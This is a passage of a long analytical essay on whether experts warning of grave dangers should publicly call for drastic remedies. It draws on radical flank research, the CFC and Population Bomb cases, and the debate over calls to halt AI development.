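More direct evidence about policies comes from six survey experiments on American political issues. Adding an extreme policy to the options made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. Participants' own positions on the issues did not appear to change, only where they placed the mainstream policy. This supports the example of the public option. However, participants compared options on a list, without opponents who could use the extreme policy to discredit the mainstream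 one.

Even if the tactic works, it does not justify recommending a measure that the warner thinks is wrong. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* accepts that people should argue for good ideas that are currently unpopular, but attacks a "Mutant Overton Window" that excuses unsound extreme ideas on tactical grounds. An engineer can honestly ask a minister to drain a reservoir if she thinks only that will save the valley, but she is deceiving the minister if she thinks lowering the water by two metres is enough and asks for draining in order to get it.

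### Radical groups and moderate ones

The radical flank effect is the rise or fall in support for moderate groups caused by the presence of more radical groups with a related aim. In the best-known test of the idea, the sociologist Herbert Haines (1984) studied the funding of American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. According to Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements, Haines found that the rise of more radical black organisations led white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. He found no general "white backlash" in the donations.

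Donations measure support better than survey answers do, but Haines could not observe what donors would have given without the radicals. Moderate organisations were also winning court cases and helping to pass civil rights laws in these years, which would have attracted money anyway. The donors were choosing between organisations, so we cannot tell from the figures whether the radicals made any particular law more likely.

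Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, used experiments to avoid these problems. Their 2,772 participants each read about two groups in the same movement, one of them moderate. Everyone read the same description of the moderate group, while the researchers separately varied the other group's aims and tactics.

In the first experiment, about animal rights, the moderate aim was to improve conditions on factory farms and the radical aim was to end all human use of animals for food. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, and the radical tactics were blocking traffic and pouring animal blood over meat delivery trucks. In the second experiment, about climate change, the moderate aim was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within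 one year. The moderate tactic was marching peacefully, and the radical tactics were damaging oil companies' property and throwing stones at their employees' cars.

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2, on a different scale, in the climate experiment. Both increases are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

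Radical aims reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group averaged 4.46 when its aim was moderate and 2.53 when it was radical. This drop was about twice as large as the one from radical tactics, which cut support from 3.94 to 2.99. The group's extreme demand also gave its moderate allies no clear benefit.

That result matters more to people warning of a danger than the main finding does, but it is not conclusive. The experiments varied tactics more sharply than aims. In the climate experiment, participants' ratings of how radical the two versions were differed by 46 points for tactics and 26 for aims. When the group protested peacefully, support for the moderates was slightly higher in both experiments if the group's aim was radical, by 0.22 and 1.75 points, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Simpson and colleagues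 also point out that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which may have exaggerated the contrast between them.

In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil, which wanted an end to new oil and gas projects, blocked the M25 motorway around London for several days. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. According to Social Change Lab's early account of the results, the share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

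People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth more. Each additional point of awareness went with a 0.09-point increase in support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would correspond to an increase in support of about 0.02 points. That is roughly a third of the actual increase in average support, from 4.35 to 4.41. Something else must account for the rest, possibly the United Nations climate conference COP27, which took place at the same time.

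Even that third may not all be due to the protests. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have learned more about Just Stop Oil and might have become keener on environmental groups for other reasons. Asking about both organisations in the same survey may also have sharpened the contrast. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies; the estimate was slightly negative but not statistically significant. One of the researchers later wrote in Big Issue, a British magazine, that people exposed to the protests were also more likely to volunteer, donate or contact their member of parliament.

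Later experiments have had mixed results on whether moderates benefit. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants an invented newspaper article about a protest movement. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in one study, which had 485 participants and concerned sustainable catering at a British university. In another, which had 455 participants and concerned an American campaign against fracking, it only reduced support for the radicals.

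*They're going too far*, a preprint about an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, may explain some of the disagreement. A radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals, not when they endorsed what the radicals had done.

In the largest experiment, extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, tested how 8,001 French people reacted to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme protests caused larger drops. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 1,600 people read about each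 protest, easily enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the American experiments.

Researchers agree more about the harm radical tactics do to the radicals than about the harm to their cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. Joly and colleagues found that people disliked obstructive climate protests but did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) reports that studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain also found that extreme tactics alienated people from the activists but not from climate action.

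### Why an expert is not a radical flank

Most of these studies concern radical tactics, but the dilemma for people who warn of a danger is mainly about radical demands. An engineer who privately tells a minister to drain a reservoir is making a radical demand by conventional means, while protesters who block a motorway to have the water lowered by two metres are using radical tactics for a moderate demand. Radical tactics and radical demands affect audiences differently, so citing Just Stop Oil as a reason to propose drastic policies confuses the two.

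Activists and experts also have different things to lose. A protest group can be unpopular and still get its cause into the news. An expert's influence depends much more on seeming competent and impartial, and other people's proposals may rest on the expert's evidence. Suppose the first engineer asks for the reservoir to be drained, and a second engineer, relying on the first's measurements of the cracks, proposes lowering the water by two metres. The second engineer may look more reasonable by comparison, but if the minister now distrusts the measurements, the case for both proposals is weaker.

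Another difference follows from the Austrian result. If moderates benefit only by disowning the radicals, moderate engineers would have to criticise their colleague in public, and the minister could easily conclude that engineers disagree about whether the dam is safe. They would have to make clear that they disputed only the remedy. The effect also requires a moderate group that can benefit, and some people argue that calls for an AI pause lack one.

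### Rowland, Molina and the ozone layer

The campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is probably the best-known case of scientists recommending a drastic measure that governments eventually adopted. CFCs are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in aerosol cans, refrigerators and foams, and as solvents. They seemed ideal because they are not flammable or toxic and hardly react with anything.

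In June 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about what happens to CFCs after their release. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer.

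When Rowland and Molina publicly called for an end to the use of CFCs in aerosol cans that September, their evidence was laboratory chemistry and calculation. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone from CFCs. Rowland later asked what use it was to make scientific predictions if people only waited for them to come true.

Manufacturers attacked the theory. DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, but argued that none existed. The president of a company that made aerosol valves complained to Rowland's university, and a trade magazine suggested that Rowland might be working for Soviet intelligence. Rowland also lost some professional standing, and for about a decade few industry groups or university chemistry departments invited him to speak.

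It is hard to say how much of this resulted from Rowland's recommending a ban. The finding alone threatened an industry worth billions of dollars, so manufacturers would have had reason to attack him even if he had never mentioned one. He was also far from completely isolated, since the National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 1978, during the dispute.

The proposal gained support quickly. Congress held hearings within months, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the government for a ban. In 1975 Oregon passed a law against CFC aerosols, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson said it would stop using CFCs in its products. The National Academy of Sciences supported the basic theory in 1976 but advised waiting up to two years before regulating. In 1978 the federal government banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols.

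Rowland and Molina clearly contributed to this. They gave campaigners and legislators a specific measure to support when the government could have funded research and waited. But the measure was less drastic than it sounded. Companies could replace CFCs with cheap hydrocarbon gases such as butane, or sell pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. Many consumers had already stopped buying CFC aerosols before the ban.

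The other uses of CFCs help to show how much substitutes mattered. Rowland kept warning about the CFCs used in refrigerators and solvents, but these had no equally cheap substitute, and American regulators did little about them for most of the next decade. The estimated danger also shrank, as the National Academy lowered its figure for the eventual loss of ozone from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% by 1984. European governments had access to the same research and had heard the same proposal, yet in 1980 the European Community settled for capping production capacity and cutting aerosol use by 30%.

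New evidence then made governments more worried. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Rowland and Molina had not predicted so large a loss over Antarctica, and later research showed that chlorine from CFCs was causing it. In September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrialised countries to halving their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a phase-out.

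Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the Antarctic hole did not drive the agreement, because negotiators could not yet be sure what had caused it. They based the treaty on longer-term global forecasts. But news of the hole almost certainly increased public concern. Industry's position had also changed by then. In 1986 American producers accepted the idea of international limits, and DuPont indicated that it could develop substitutes within several years if regulation created a market for them.

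That makes substitutes hard to treat as a separate cause. Companies had little reason to pay for alternatives while CFCs were legal and cheap, so the threat of a ban helped produce the technology that made a ban practical. After 1978, Rowland's proposal probably mattered most in this indirect way. Cheap substitutes explain why the proposal led so quickly to the aerosol ban. For the treaty, new evidence and the prospect of substitutes seem more important than the 1974 call for a ban. Without the early warning, though, scientists might have taken longer to connect the hole to CFCs.

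Rowland and Molina shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had also studied ozone. By then Rowland's recommendation looked sensible. If measurements in the 1980s had shown that the ozone layer was safe, people might have remembered him as an alarmist who had damaged a harmless industry.

### Ehrlich and *The Population Bomb*

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, also predicted a disaster and recommended measures that many people found unacceptable. *The Population Bomb* (1968) opens by saying that humanity has lost the battle to feed itself and that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" whatever governments do. The book sold millions of copies, and Ehrlich became a regular guest on American television.

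Famines killed many people in the 1970s, but far fewer than hundreds of millions. Farmers in Asia greatly increased their harvests with new varieties of wheat and rice, which were already spreading in India and Pakistan when the book came out. Ehrlich could not claim that his warning had prevented the disaster, since plant breeders had begun their work decades earlier. He could more reasonably claim to have drawn attention to population growth and its effects on the environment.

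Ehrlich proposed taxes that would penalise large families, and argued that the United States should stop sending food to countries he considered beyond help. He also wrote that the American government should have supported a proposal to sterilise Indian men with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause". He discussed putting sterilising drugs in water supplies, but noted that no suitable drug existed.

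People could object to these proposals as soon as they read them, but the forecasts took a decade to prove wrong. The proposals and the failed forecasts then made each other look worse. Some readers might have excused the coercion as a response to an emergency if the famines had come. Because they didn't, Ehrlich seemed to have proposed violating people's rights to prevent something that was never going to happen. He damaged his credibility further by losing a bet with the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich had bet in 1980 that the prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years, but they fell, and he paid Simon $576.07.

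We cannot tell how much of the damage to Ehrlich's credibility came from his forecasts and how much from his proposed remedies, because he was responsible for both. The damage also depended on the audience. Economists and opponents of environmental regulation still cite him as the typical false prophet, but other ecologists continued to respect him, and in 1990 he won the Crafoord Prize, a leading award in his field.

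His case also shows that getting a drastic measure considered is not always good. During a state of emergency between 1975 and 1977, India's government sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure or by force. It would be wrong to blame Ehrlich's book, because the government had its own population programme and its own reasons. But officials in several countries had come to accept coercion as a response to population growth, and the people who had argued for it were wrong about how urgent the danger was.

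### Why remembered successes mislead

Many ideas that once seemed unthinkable later became law, but this is weaker evidence for making bold proposals than it seems, because somebody has to be the first to propose any new policy. Suppose that experts make 500 drastic proposals and governments eventually adopt ten. A historian who starts from those ten laws will find an early, unpopular advocate behind each one, even though 98% of the proposals failed.

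The 2% success rate also doesn't show that proposing a measure helps. We would also need to know how often governments adopted drastic measures that no expert had pressed for in advance, as Britain did in March 2020. If that happened just as often for comparable dangers, the early advocates made no difference.

A proposal also looks less extreme once it has succeeded. After a government has banned CFC aerosols and shops sell pump sprays instead, it is hard to remember why anyone thought the ban extreme. A proposal that failed still looks extreme, so people tend to classify it as a bad idea rather than a good one ahead of its time. Most failures are forgotten. Ehrlich's is an exception because his book was famous, but an adviser who loses a minister's confidence over an unwelcome memo may leave no public record.

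The research on radical flanks has a similar weakness. Simpson and colleagues quote a warning by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock that it "tends to reflect biases of case selection and context". Researchers are more likely to study movements that won, and radicals may appear because a moderate group is already succeeding. It would be better to list every drastic proposal that experts made about a set of dangers in a given year, before anyone knew the results, and follow them all. On a list drawn up in 1984, Rowland's call to restrict the remaining uses of CFCs would have looked like a failure.

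## Should people who want AI development halted say so?

Some researchers and campaigners fear that companies will build AI systems more capable than people, lose control of them and cause human extinction. Those who think only a halt would prevent this have to decide whether to ask for one. Others who share the fear ask for milder measures, such as public safety reports, outside audits and legal protection for employees who report dangers.

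Calls for a pause differ in what they would stop and where, so an objection to one may not apply to another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), an American research organisation, wants major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide until somebody knows how to build it safely. A bill introduced in the US Congress in March 2026 would stop the construction of data centres in the United States.

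### Why some people advise restraint

The simplest argument against openly calling for a pause is that it makes a person easy to dismiss. One critic wrote in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* that protesters who blockade an AI company's office over extinction risk will look like a "doomsayer caricature", because scientists do not agree about this danger the way they do about climate change.

That objection is partly about blockades, but a polite call for a pause can also cause trouble later. Suppose a policy analyst publicly supports a pause and then drafts a law requiring audits. A company that opposes the law can quote the earlier statement and tell legislators that audits are a step towards closing the industry. Even if the analyst wants only audits for now, they will have to spend their meeting with legislators explaining that.

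But opponents also attack mild laws. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to have safety protocols and undergo annual audits. The leading AI companies fought it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Asking for modest measures did not prevent the veto, but we do not know whether the bill would have reached the governor if its backers had all been calling for a halt.

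### Leicht's case against a pause

In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. He thinks AI development has gone better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Hardware shortages have slowed progress enough to give people time to respond to the risks, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. In his view, a halt would put these advantages at risk because development might restart somewhere worse.

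Leicht doubts that Congress would pass a pause. Support for a pause comes mainly from the populist left and the populist right, and he notes that earlier ideas with this kind of backing, such as capping credit card interest, have had little success. He predicts that moderate legislators will instead denounce the pause, because this is an easy way to show that their own proposals are not hostile to technology or growth.

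If a pause did pass, Leicht thinks it would probably be the wrong one. To win a majority, its supporters would need allies who worry about jobs, inequality, the environment and the power of technology companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers who study extreme risks. Most of these causes have larger constituencies than extinction does, so safety advocates would lose arguments over the details of the pause. Politicians facing an election would also want a quick victory, and Congress can pass a law much faster than diplomats can negotiate a treaty.

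The result would be a pause in the United States alone. Leicht argues that this would be worse for safety than no pause, because money, chips and researchers would move abroad, where American voters would have no say over them. Even a treaty could fail if one country refused to join and became a haven for AI companies.

Paul Christiano, who is much more favourable to a pause, shares part of this worry. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause would significantly reduce the risk, but he thought a pause in the West alone would have ambiguous effects. It might move development to countries with laxer rules, and companies might later catch up quickly using the extra hardware made during the pause.

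So Leicht has a good argument against asking for a national pause. His argument against asking for a treaty depends on how often a campaign for a treaty leads to a national pause instead. One of Christiano's readers estimated that a strong treaty would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%. A campaign that made the treaty one percentage point more likely would therefore cut the overall risk by 0.1 points. If a national pause raised the risk to 62%, the campaign would lose that gain if it also made a national pause five points more likely. If a national pause raised the risk to 65%, making it two points more likely would be enough to cancel the gain.

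Leicht also rejects the hope that calls for a pause will make moderates look reasonable. This radical flank effect depends on moderates who want broadly the same thing by gentler means, and he sees none. Centrist Democrats, he says, called the data-centre bill "idiocy" and "China First" within hours and did not propose a milder version. He expects any moderate who borrowed from the campaign to take its warnings about jobs and leave out extinction. A diluted pause may also do harm, whereas a climate activist can welcome almost any law that cuts emissions.

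This is hard to reconcile with Leicht's prediction that moderates will denounce the pause to make their own proposals look sensible. If a senator can win support for an audit law by denouncing the pause, the campaign for a pause has helped the audit law, and audits are part of Leicht's own plan. In the Austrian experiment, too, moderates benefited from publicly disowning the radicals. Leicht accepts that good policies need overreaching ones beside them, but he would prefer the radical position to be sounder, less prominent and further from the political fringe. His evidence about moderates covers only the first days after one bill.

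Leicht would start with rules on transparency, safety reporting and whistleblowers. He would then build a closely supervised market for independent assessors, and use their findings to decide which further laws are needed. He thinks governments could do this within months to years. People who expect dangerous systems sooner will find the plan too slow.

### Does silence make a halt unthinkable?

In October 2023 Leahy and Gabe argued that people who keep quiet about wanting a halt help create the obstacle they complain of. When Leahy and Gabe called for a halt, people often replied that most of the AI safety community disagreed. The pair believed that many in the community privately supported a halt but had endorsed milder proposals much more loudly.

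Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company says what protections it will need before it develops more dangerous models, and when it would have to stop. They say Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used such a policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They add that the research group ARC described its own proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. In their view, experts who praised the middle ground while privately wanting a moratorium helped make it look extreme.

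Leahy and Gabe accept that anyone who speaks up will suffer for it personally at first, so they propose that people speak up together. If a major funder, a research group and the safety staff of AI companies all announced that AI progress should stop, none of them would look like a lone eccentric. The experiments on false alarms suggest that people would find it easier to speak up alongside others. But the plan works only if enough of these people agree with the announcement.

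### How many experts privately want a halt?

One reader asked whether staff at AI safety organisations really wanted a halt, and worried that Leahy and Gabe's demand for honesty would lead to accusations that "genuine disagreement is secret dishonesty". Another suspected that salaries and influence kept people quiet. Leahy and Gabe rely on private conversations, and so does MIRI when it claims that many people at more cautious organisations privately agree with it. Neither gives a count, and outsiders cannot check what people said.

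Leahy and Gabe ask people whether AI progress would stop "in a saner world", and someone can answer yes without calling for a halt. Christiano, whom they singled out for his silence, published his views at about the same time. He wrote that in an ideal world the safest action would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared, which is close to a yes. But he did not want a pause to be the only option considered, and he thought good company policies could bring most of the benefit. Leahy and Gabe could leave a conversation with someone like Christiano believing that he wanted a halt, when he thought he had explained why he was not asking for one.

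Some people who fear AI cannot honestly demand a halt without qualification. In the discussion of an essay by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, one participant who put the danger at about 25% compared calls to stop AI with the Iranian left's calls to end the Shah's regime. The regime did end, but what replaced it made the demand look unwise. This participant would not say "stop" without specifying how. Another replied that people with such views often wish AI development would stop but give outsiders the impression that they think stopping is naive. The first participant admitted doing this and promised to say more consistently that they wished people would not build such systems.

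An anonymous survey could clear up some of this confusion if it had separate questions on whether a worldwide halt would reduce the danger, whether a national halt would, and whether experts should campaign for either now.

### Is it dishonest to ask for second best?

The reader who defended campaigning for a lower minimum wage than one wants also objected to Leahy and Gabe calling concealment "lying". Concealment can be misleading, and perhaps dishonest, but most people would not call it a lie, and it is debatable whether it is as bad as lying.

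Christiano's readers argued about a related demand, that experts should say publicly that a good enough pause would solve the problem. One called this a purity test and compared it to requiring every climate scientist to say that ending capitalism would stop climate change, a claim he thought true but useless to the climate cause. Another replied that describing what would work is different from endorsing it as a policy. He said an expert can write in the same paragraph that a worldwide pause would be safest and that it is better to ask for audits this year. He wanted such a sentence in every detailed policy proposal whose writers agreed with it, but did not need it on bumper stickers.

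This distinction answers much of the charge of lying. People who oppose a pause because they expect governments to carry it out badly are giving their real opinion, while people who think a pause would be the best policy, but leave it out only because they expect officials to refuse, are censoring themselves. When someone doesn't call for a pause, officials cannot tell which group that person belongs to.

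Christiano showed that an expert can state the ideal measure and still recommend another. Holden Karnofsky did something similar in *We're Not Ready* (2023), after people told him it would help if he said publicly whether he favoured a pause. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties gave readers a reason to discount his view, but readers would have had more reason to feel deceived if they had learned of them later.

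Leaving out the danger is worse than leaving out the remedy. Another of Leahy and Gabe's readers described a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which a senator reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The senator then asked about jobs, and Altman answered that question. When pressed for his worst fear, he spoke of significant harm to the world but did not mention extinction. The reader considered this a lie of omission. Whether or not that is fair, legislators who have not heard how bad the danger might be cannot judge whether a drastic remedy is worth discussing.

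### Does plain speaking work?

MIRI publicly calls for a halt to AI development mainly because it thinks governments will take such a drastic step only if legislators understand that the alternative is everyone's death. It expects ordinary political bargaining to water down any measure based on a weaker understanding. It also thinks that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that enough organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach. MIRI accepts that officials may discount its views or stop inviting it in the short term, in exchange for a reputation as "straight shooters".

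MIRI calls bluntly for a shutdown, but it also makes a smaller request. It asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the international controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous development if they later decided to. In the dam example, this is like asking the minister to prepare a plan for draining the reservoir without yet agreeing to drain it.

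Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, adds that people react to how a speaker seems to feel about a warning, and treat fears as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of them. He recalls a dinner at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligent AI wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

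Soares's main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals to comment on it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. But Soares reports that cold emails to famous people got few replies, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

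This evidence gives some support to speaking candidly, but the sample is small and partly self-selected, and praising a book about a danger is easier than voting for a halt. Soares wrote that some members of Congress had praised the book privately but none had yet been willing to endorse it publicly. His bluntness had not stopped them from listening, but they apparently still thought it politically risky to agree with him openly.

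Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, objected that the dinner Soares cited showed which concerns officials might share, but not that people should voice those concerns more confidently. He thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in 2023, and that blunt advocates had done much of the persuading since. Shlegeris also warned against treating a contested claim as obvious, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid.

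Soares and Shlegeris also disagreed about Senate Bill 1047. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more explicitly that AI threatened extinction. One of the drafters thought the veto proved him wrong, since a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion, because he thought politicians had understood the bill as regulation of an ordinary new industry, and that nobody who feared extinction would ask only for annual reports. He admits that the evidence fits both views. Shlegeris thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and could not see whose support it would have gained. As Soares remembers it, he had told the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate. So he and Shlegeris may have disagreed more about the bill's purpose than about its chances of passing.

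Soares advises people to speak confidently without exaggerating, and says they can be polite and accept disagreement. But he dislikes it when people who think the danger is substantial call it a small risk worth insuring against. An expert who thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe can state that number firmly and call the situation reckless. Experts who leave out the number to sound more certain give up the protection a stated probability would give their credibility if the harm does not occur.

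In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, Leahy's co-author, reports that experts had told the campaign group ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign on those subjects. One commenter replied that he did not know who these experts were or exactly what they had said. The figures are evidence against the claim that politicians refuse to listen, but a lawmaker who backs a campaign for binding regulation commits to much less than a halt.

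### Inside and outside games

People who want a halt and people who want audits may be able to help each other without saying the same thing. Holly Elmore, an American campaigner for an indefinite worldwide pause, argued this in 2023. She used "inside game" to mean working within a system to change it, such as by joining an AI company or seeking influence in government, and "outside game" to mean putting pressure on it from outside through protests and open letters. Elmore thought AI safety advocates had neglected the outside game, partly because many people had until recently dismissed their fears as science fiction.

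Elmore took the idea from animal welfare, where she used to work. The Good Food Institute celebrates when the meat producer Tyson Foods invests in a company developing slaughter-free meat, while the Humane League attacks Tyson on social media. More radical activists break into farms to film the animals. A company has more reason to promise better conditions when refusing would bring worse publicity. Elmore thinks public pressure could similarly make AI companies more willing to let outside researchers test their models.

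She also thinks that calling for a pause changes the starting point of the debate. If the default is that nobody builds such systems, companies have to prove their products safe, and a strict licensing law looks like a compromise. Elmore considers "Pause AI" hard to misinterpret in a harmful way, whereas Leicht thinks even its best versions are too close to bad ones. She accepts that a pause could backfire if it limited computing power while researchers kept improving their algorithms, because the first large system built afterwards might be unexpectedly powerful.

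Her argument assumes that the public and officials can tell the groups apart. Leicht doubts that they will in the September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Few people know the field well, so a protest may be the only thing a legislator has heard about it. Opponents also have a reason to blame every organisation for the worst behaviour of any of them, and shared funding makes this easier. Leicht reports that senior American officials were already tracking where AI safety money went and readily dismissing advice they could trace to the major funders.

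Elmore answers that as more people discuss the danger, one person's conduct affects everyone else's reputation less. She adds that animal campaigners seldom worry about this. But in the experiment on environmental scientists, the arrested activist reduced people's trust in the whole field. Violence could reduce it further. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that after somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in April 2026, police arrested a man who had written online about existential risk from AI. Peaceful campaigners had no control over the attack, but their opponents could still mention it.

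Some audiences can probably tell the two groups apart better than others. An official who meets both regularly can learn what each wants, while a voter who sees a protest on the news may not. Moderates can make the difference clearer by publicly criticising a pause, which is honest if they think it is a bad policy. If they privately want a pause, criticising it would mislead people more actively than staying silent, and would make it harder to propose. A division of labour is therefore honest only if both groups mean what they say.

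### Facts, honesty and the size of the danger

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could send legislators' offices the same request for audits, with or without a statement that its author favours a worldwide halt, and count how many offices agree to a meeting. That would be a more direct test of whether candour reduces access to legislators than book endorsements or a vetoed bill. Nobody can test in advance whether a national pause would drive AI development abroad, but economists could study how companies in other industries responded to national bans.

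No experiment can settle how candid an expert should be with the people they advise. Leahy and Gabe think people should be honest about grave matters even if they expect honesty to increase the danger. Others judge each statement by its likely results, or think experts may choose what to emphasise as long as they answer questions truthfully.

People also disagree about how large the danger is, and so about which remedies would be adequate. Christiano thought that very good company policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but that a remaining 1% chance of extinction would still be a lot, and that a more pessimistic person might expect 10% or more to remain. Two experts could therefore agree about what Congress will accept and still disagree about whether asking for that is enough.

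Leicht says his argument should persuade even people who accept the campaigners' view of the risk. But for someone who thinks disaster is 90% likely by default, a badly designed pause can add at most ten percentage points to the risk, whereas for someone who thinks it is 10% likely, the pause could add up to ninety. Leicht acknowledges that a committed believer might prefer any change of course to "heading for doom by default", and replies that he does not think the world is on that path.

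## What did calls to halt AI do to their authors' standing and to the options considered?

People who called for a halt to AI were ridiculed but also gained a larger audience, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on their credibility. The range of options considered widened. In March 2023 the White House press secretary laughed when a reporter read out a warning that everyone would die without a pause. In September 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill to impose a pause, days after the heads of the largest AI companies had called for slower progress. But no government had adopted a general halt by early December 2026, and an alarming security incident, faster technical progress and local anger about data centres explain much of the widening.

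### The pause letter and the article in *TIME*

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for *TIME* he called for an indefinite, worldwide shutdown of large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

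Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* argued that bombing a Chinese or American data centre would start a war, and dismissed extinction by AI as a "fantasy problem". We cannot tell whether the proposed airstrikes made the writer doubt the danger, because the article gave other reasons for doubt, such as the limits of AI models at the time.

On 31 March Peter Doocy of Fox News read Yudkowsky's prediction to Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". She and several others in the room laughed, according to Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*. In the transcript in Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*, she also says that officials had seen the letter, were taking the subject "very seriously" and had published a blueprint the previous October.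 She pointed to existing policy and did not discuss a pause.

This laughter is weak evidence of how much recommending a halt harms credibility, though people often cite it as proof that the idea was unthinkable. Doocy's quotation combined the remedy with a prediction that everyone would die, and Jean-Pierre was at least partly laughing at his delivery. RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors* (2023) opposed a pause but "saw nothing to chuckle at", because such warnings might succeed in stopping a useful technology.

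Yudkowsky's audience grew. He gave a TED talk and appeared on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman, and TIME put him on its list of 100 people in AI. He told the magazine that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void". But a later profile in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, says his blunt predictions have led some people to dismiss him as an extremist or a crank. It also calls him a central figure in the history of AI.

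The letter had no visible effect on what the companies did that year. They went on training larger models.

### Attacks on people who asked for less

If recommending a halt were what damaged advocates, those who asked for milder measures should have had an easier time. Many did not.

California's audit bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required developers to be able to shut them down. Opponents described it as a threat to the whole industry, and some claimed that it could send developers to prison for failing to foresee misuse, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said was false. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's Senate Bill 53, which requires large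 developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Wiener got part of what he wanted by asking for less, although even his first bill fell far short of a halt.

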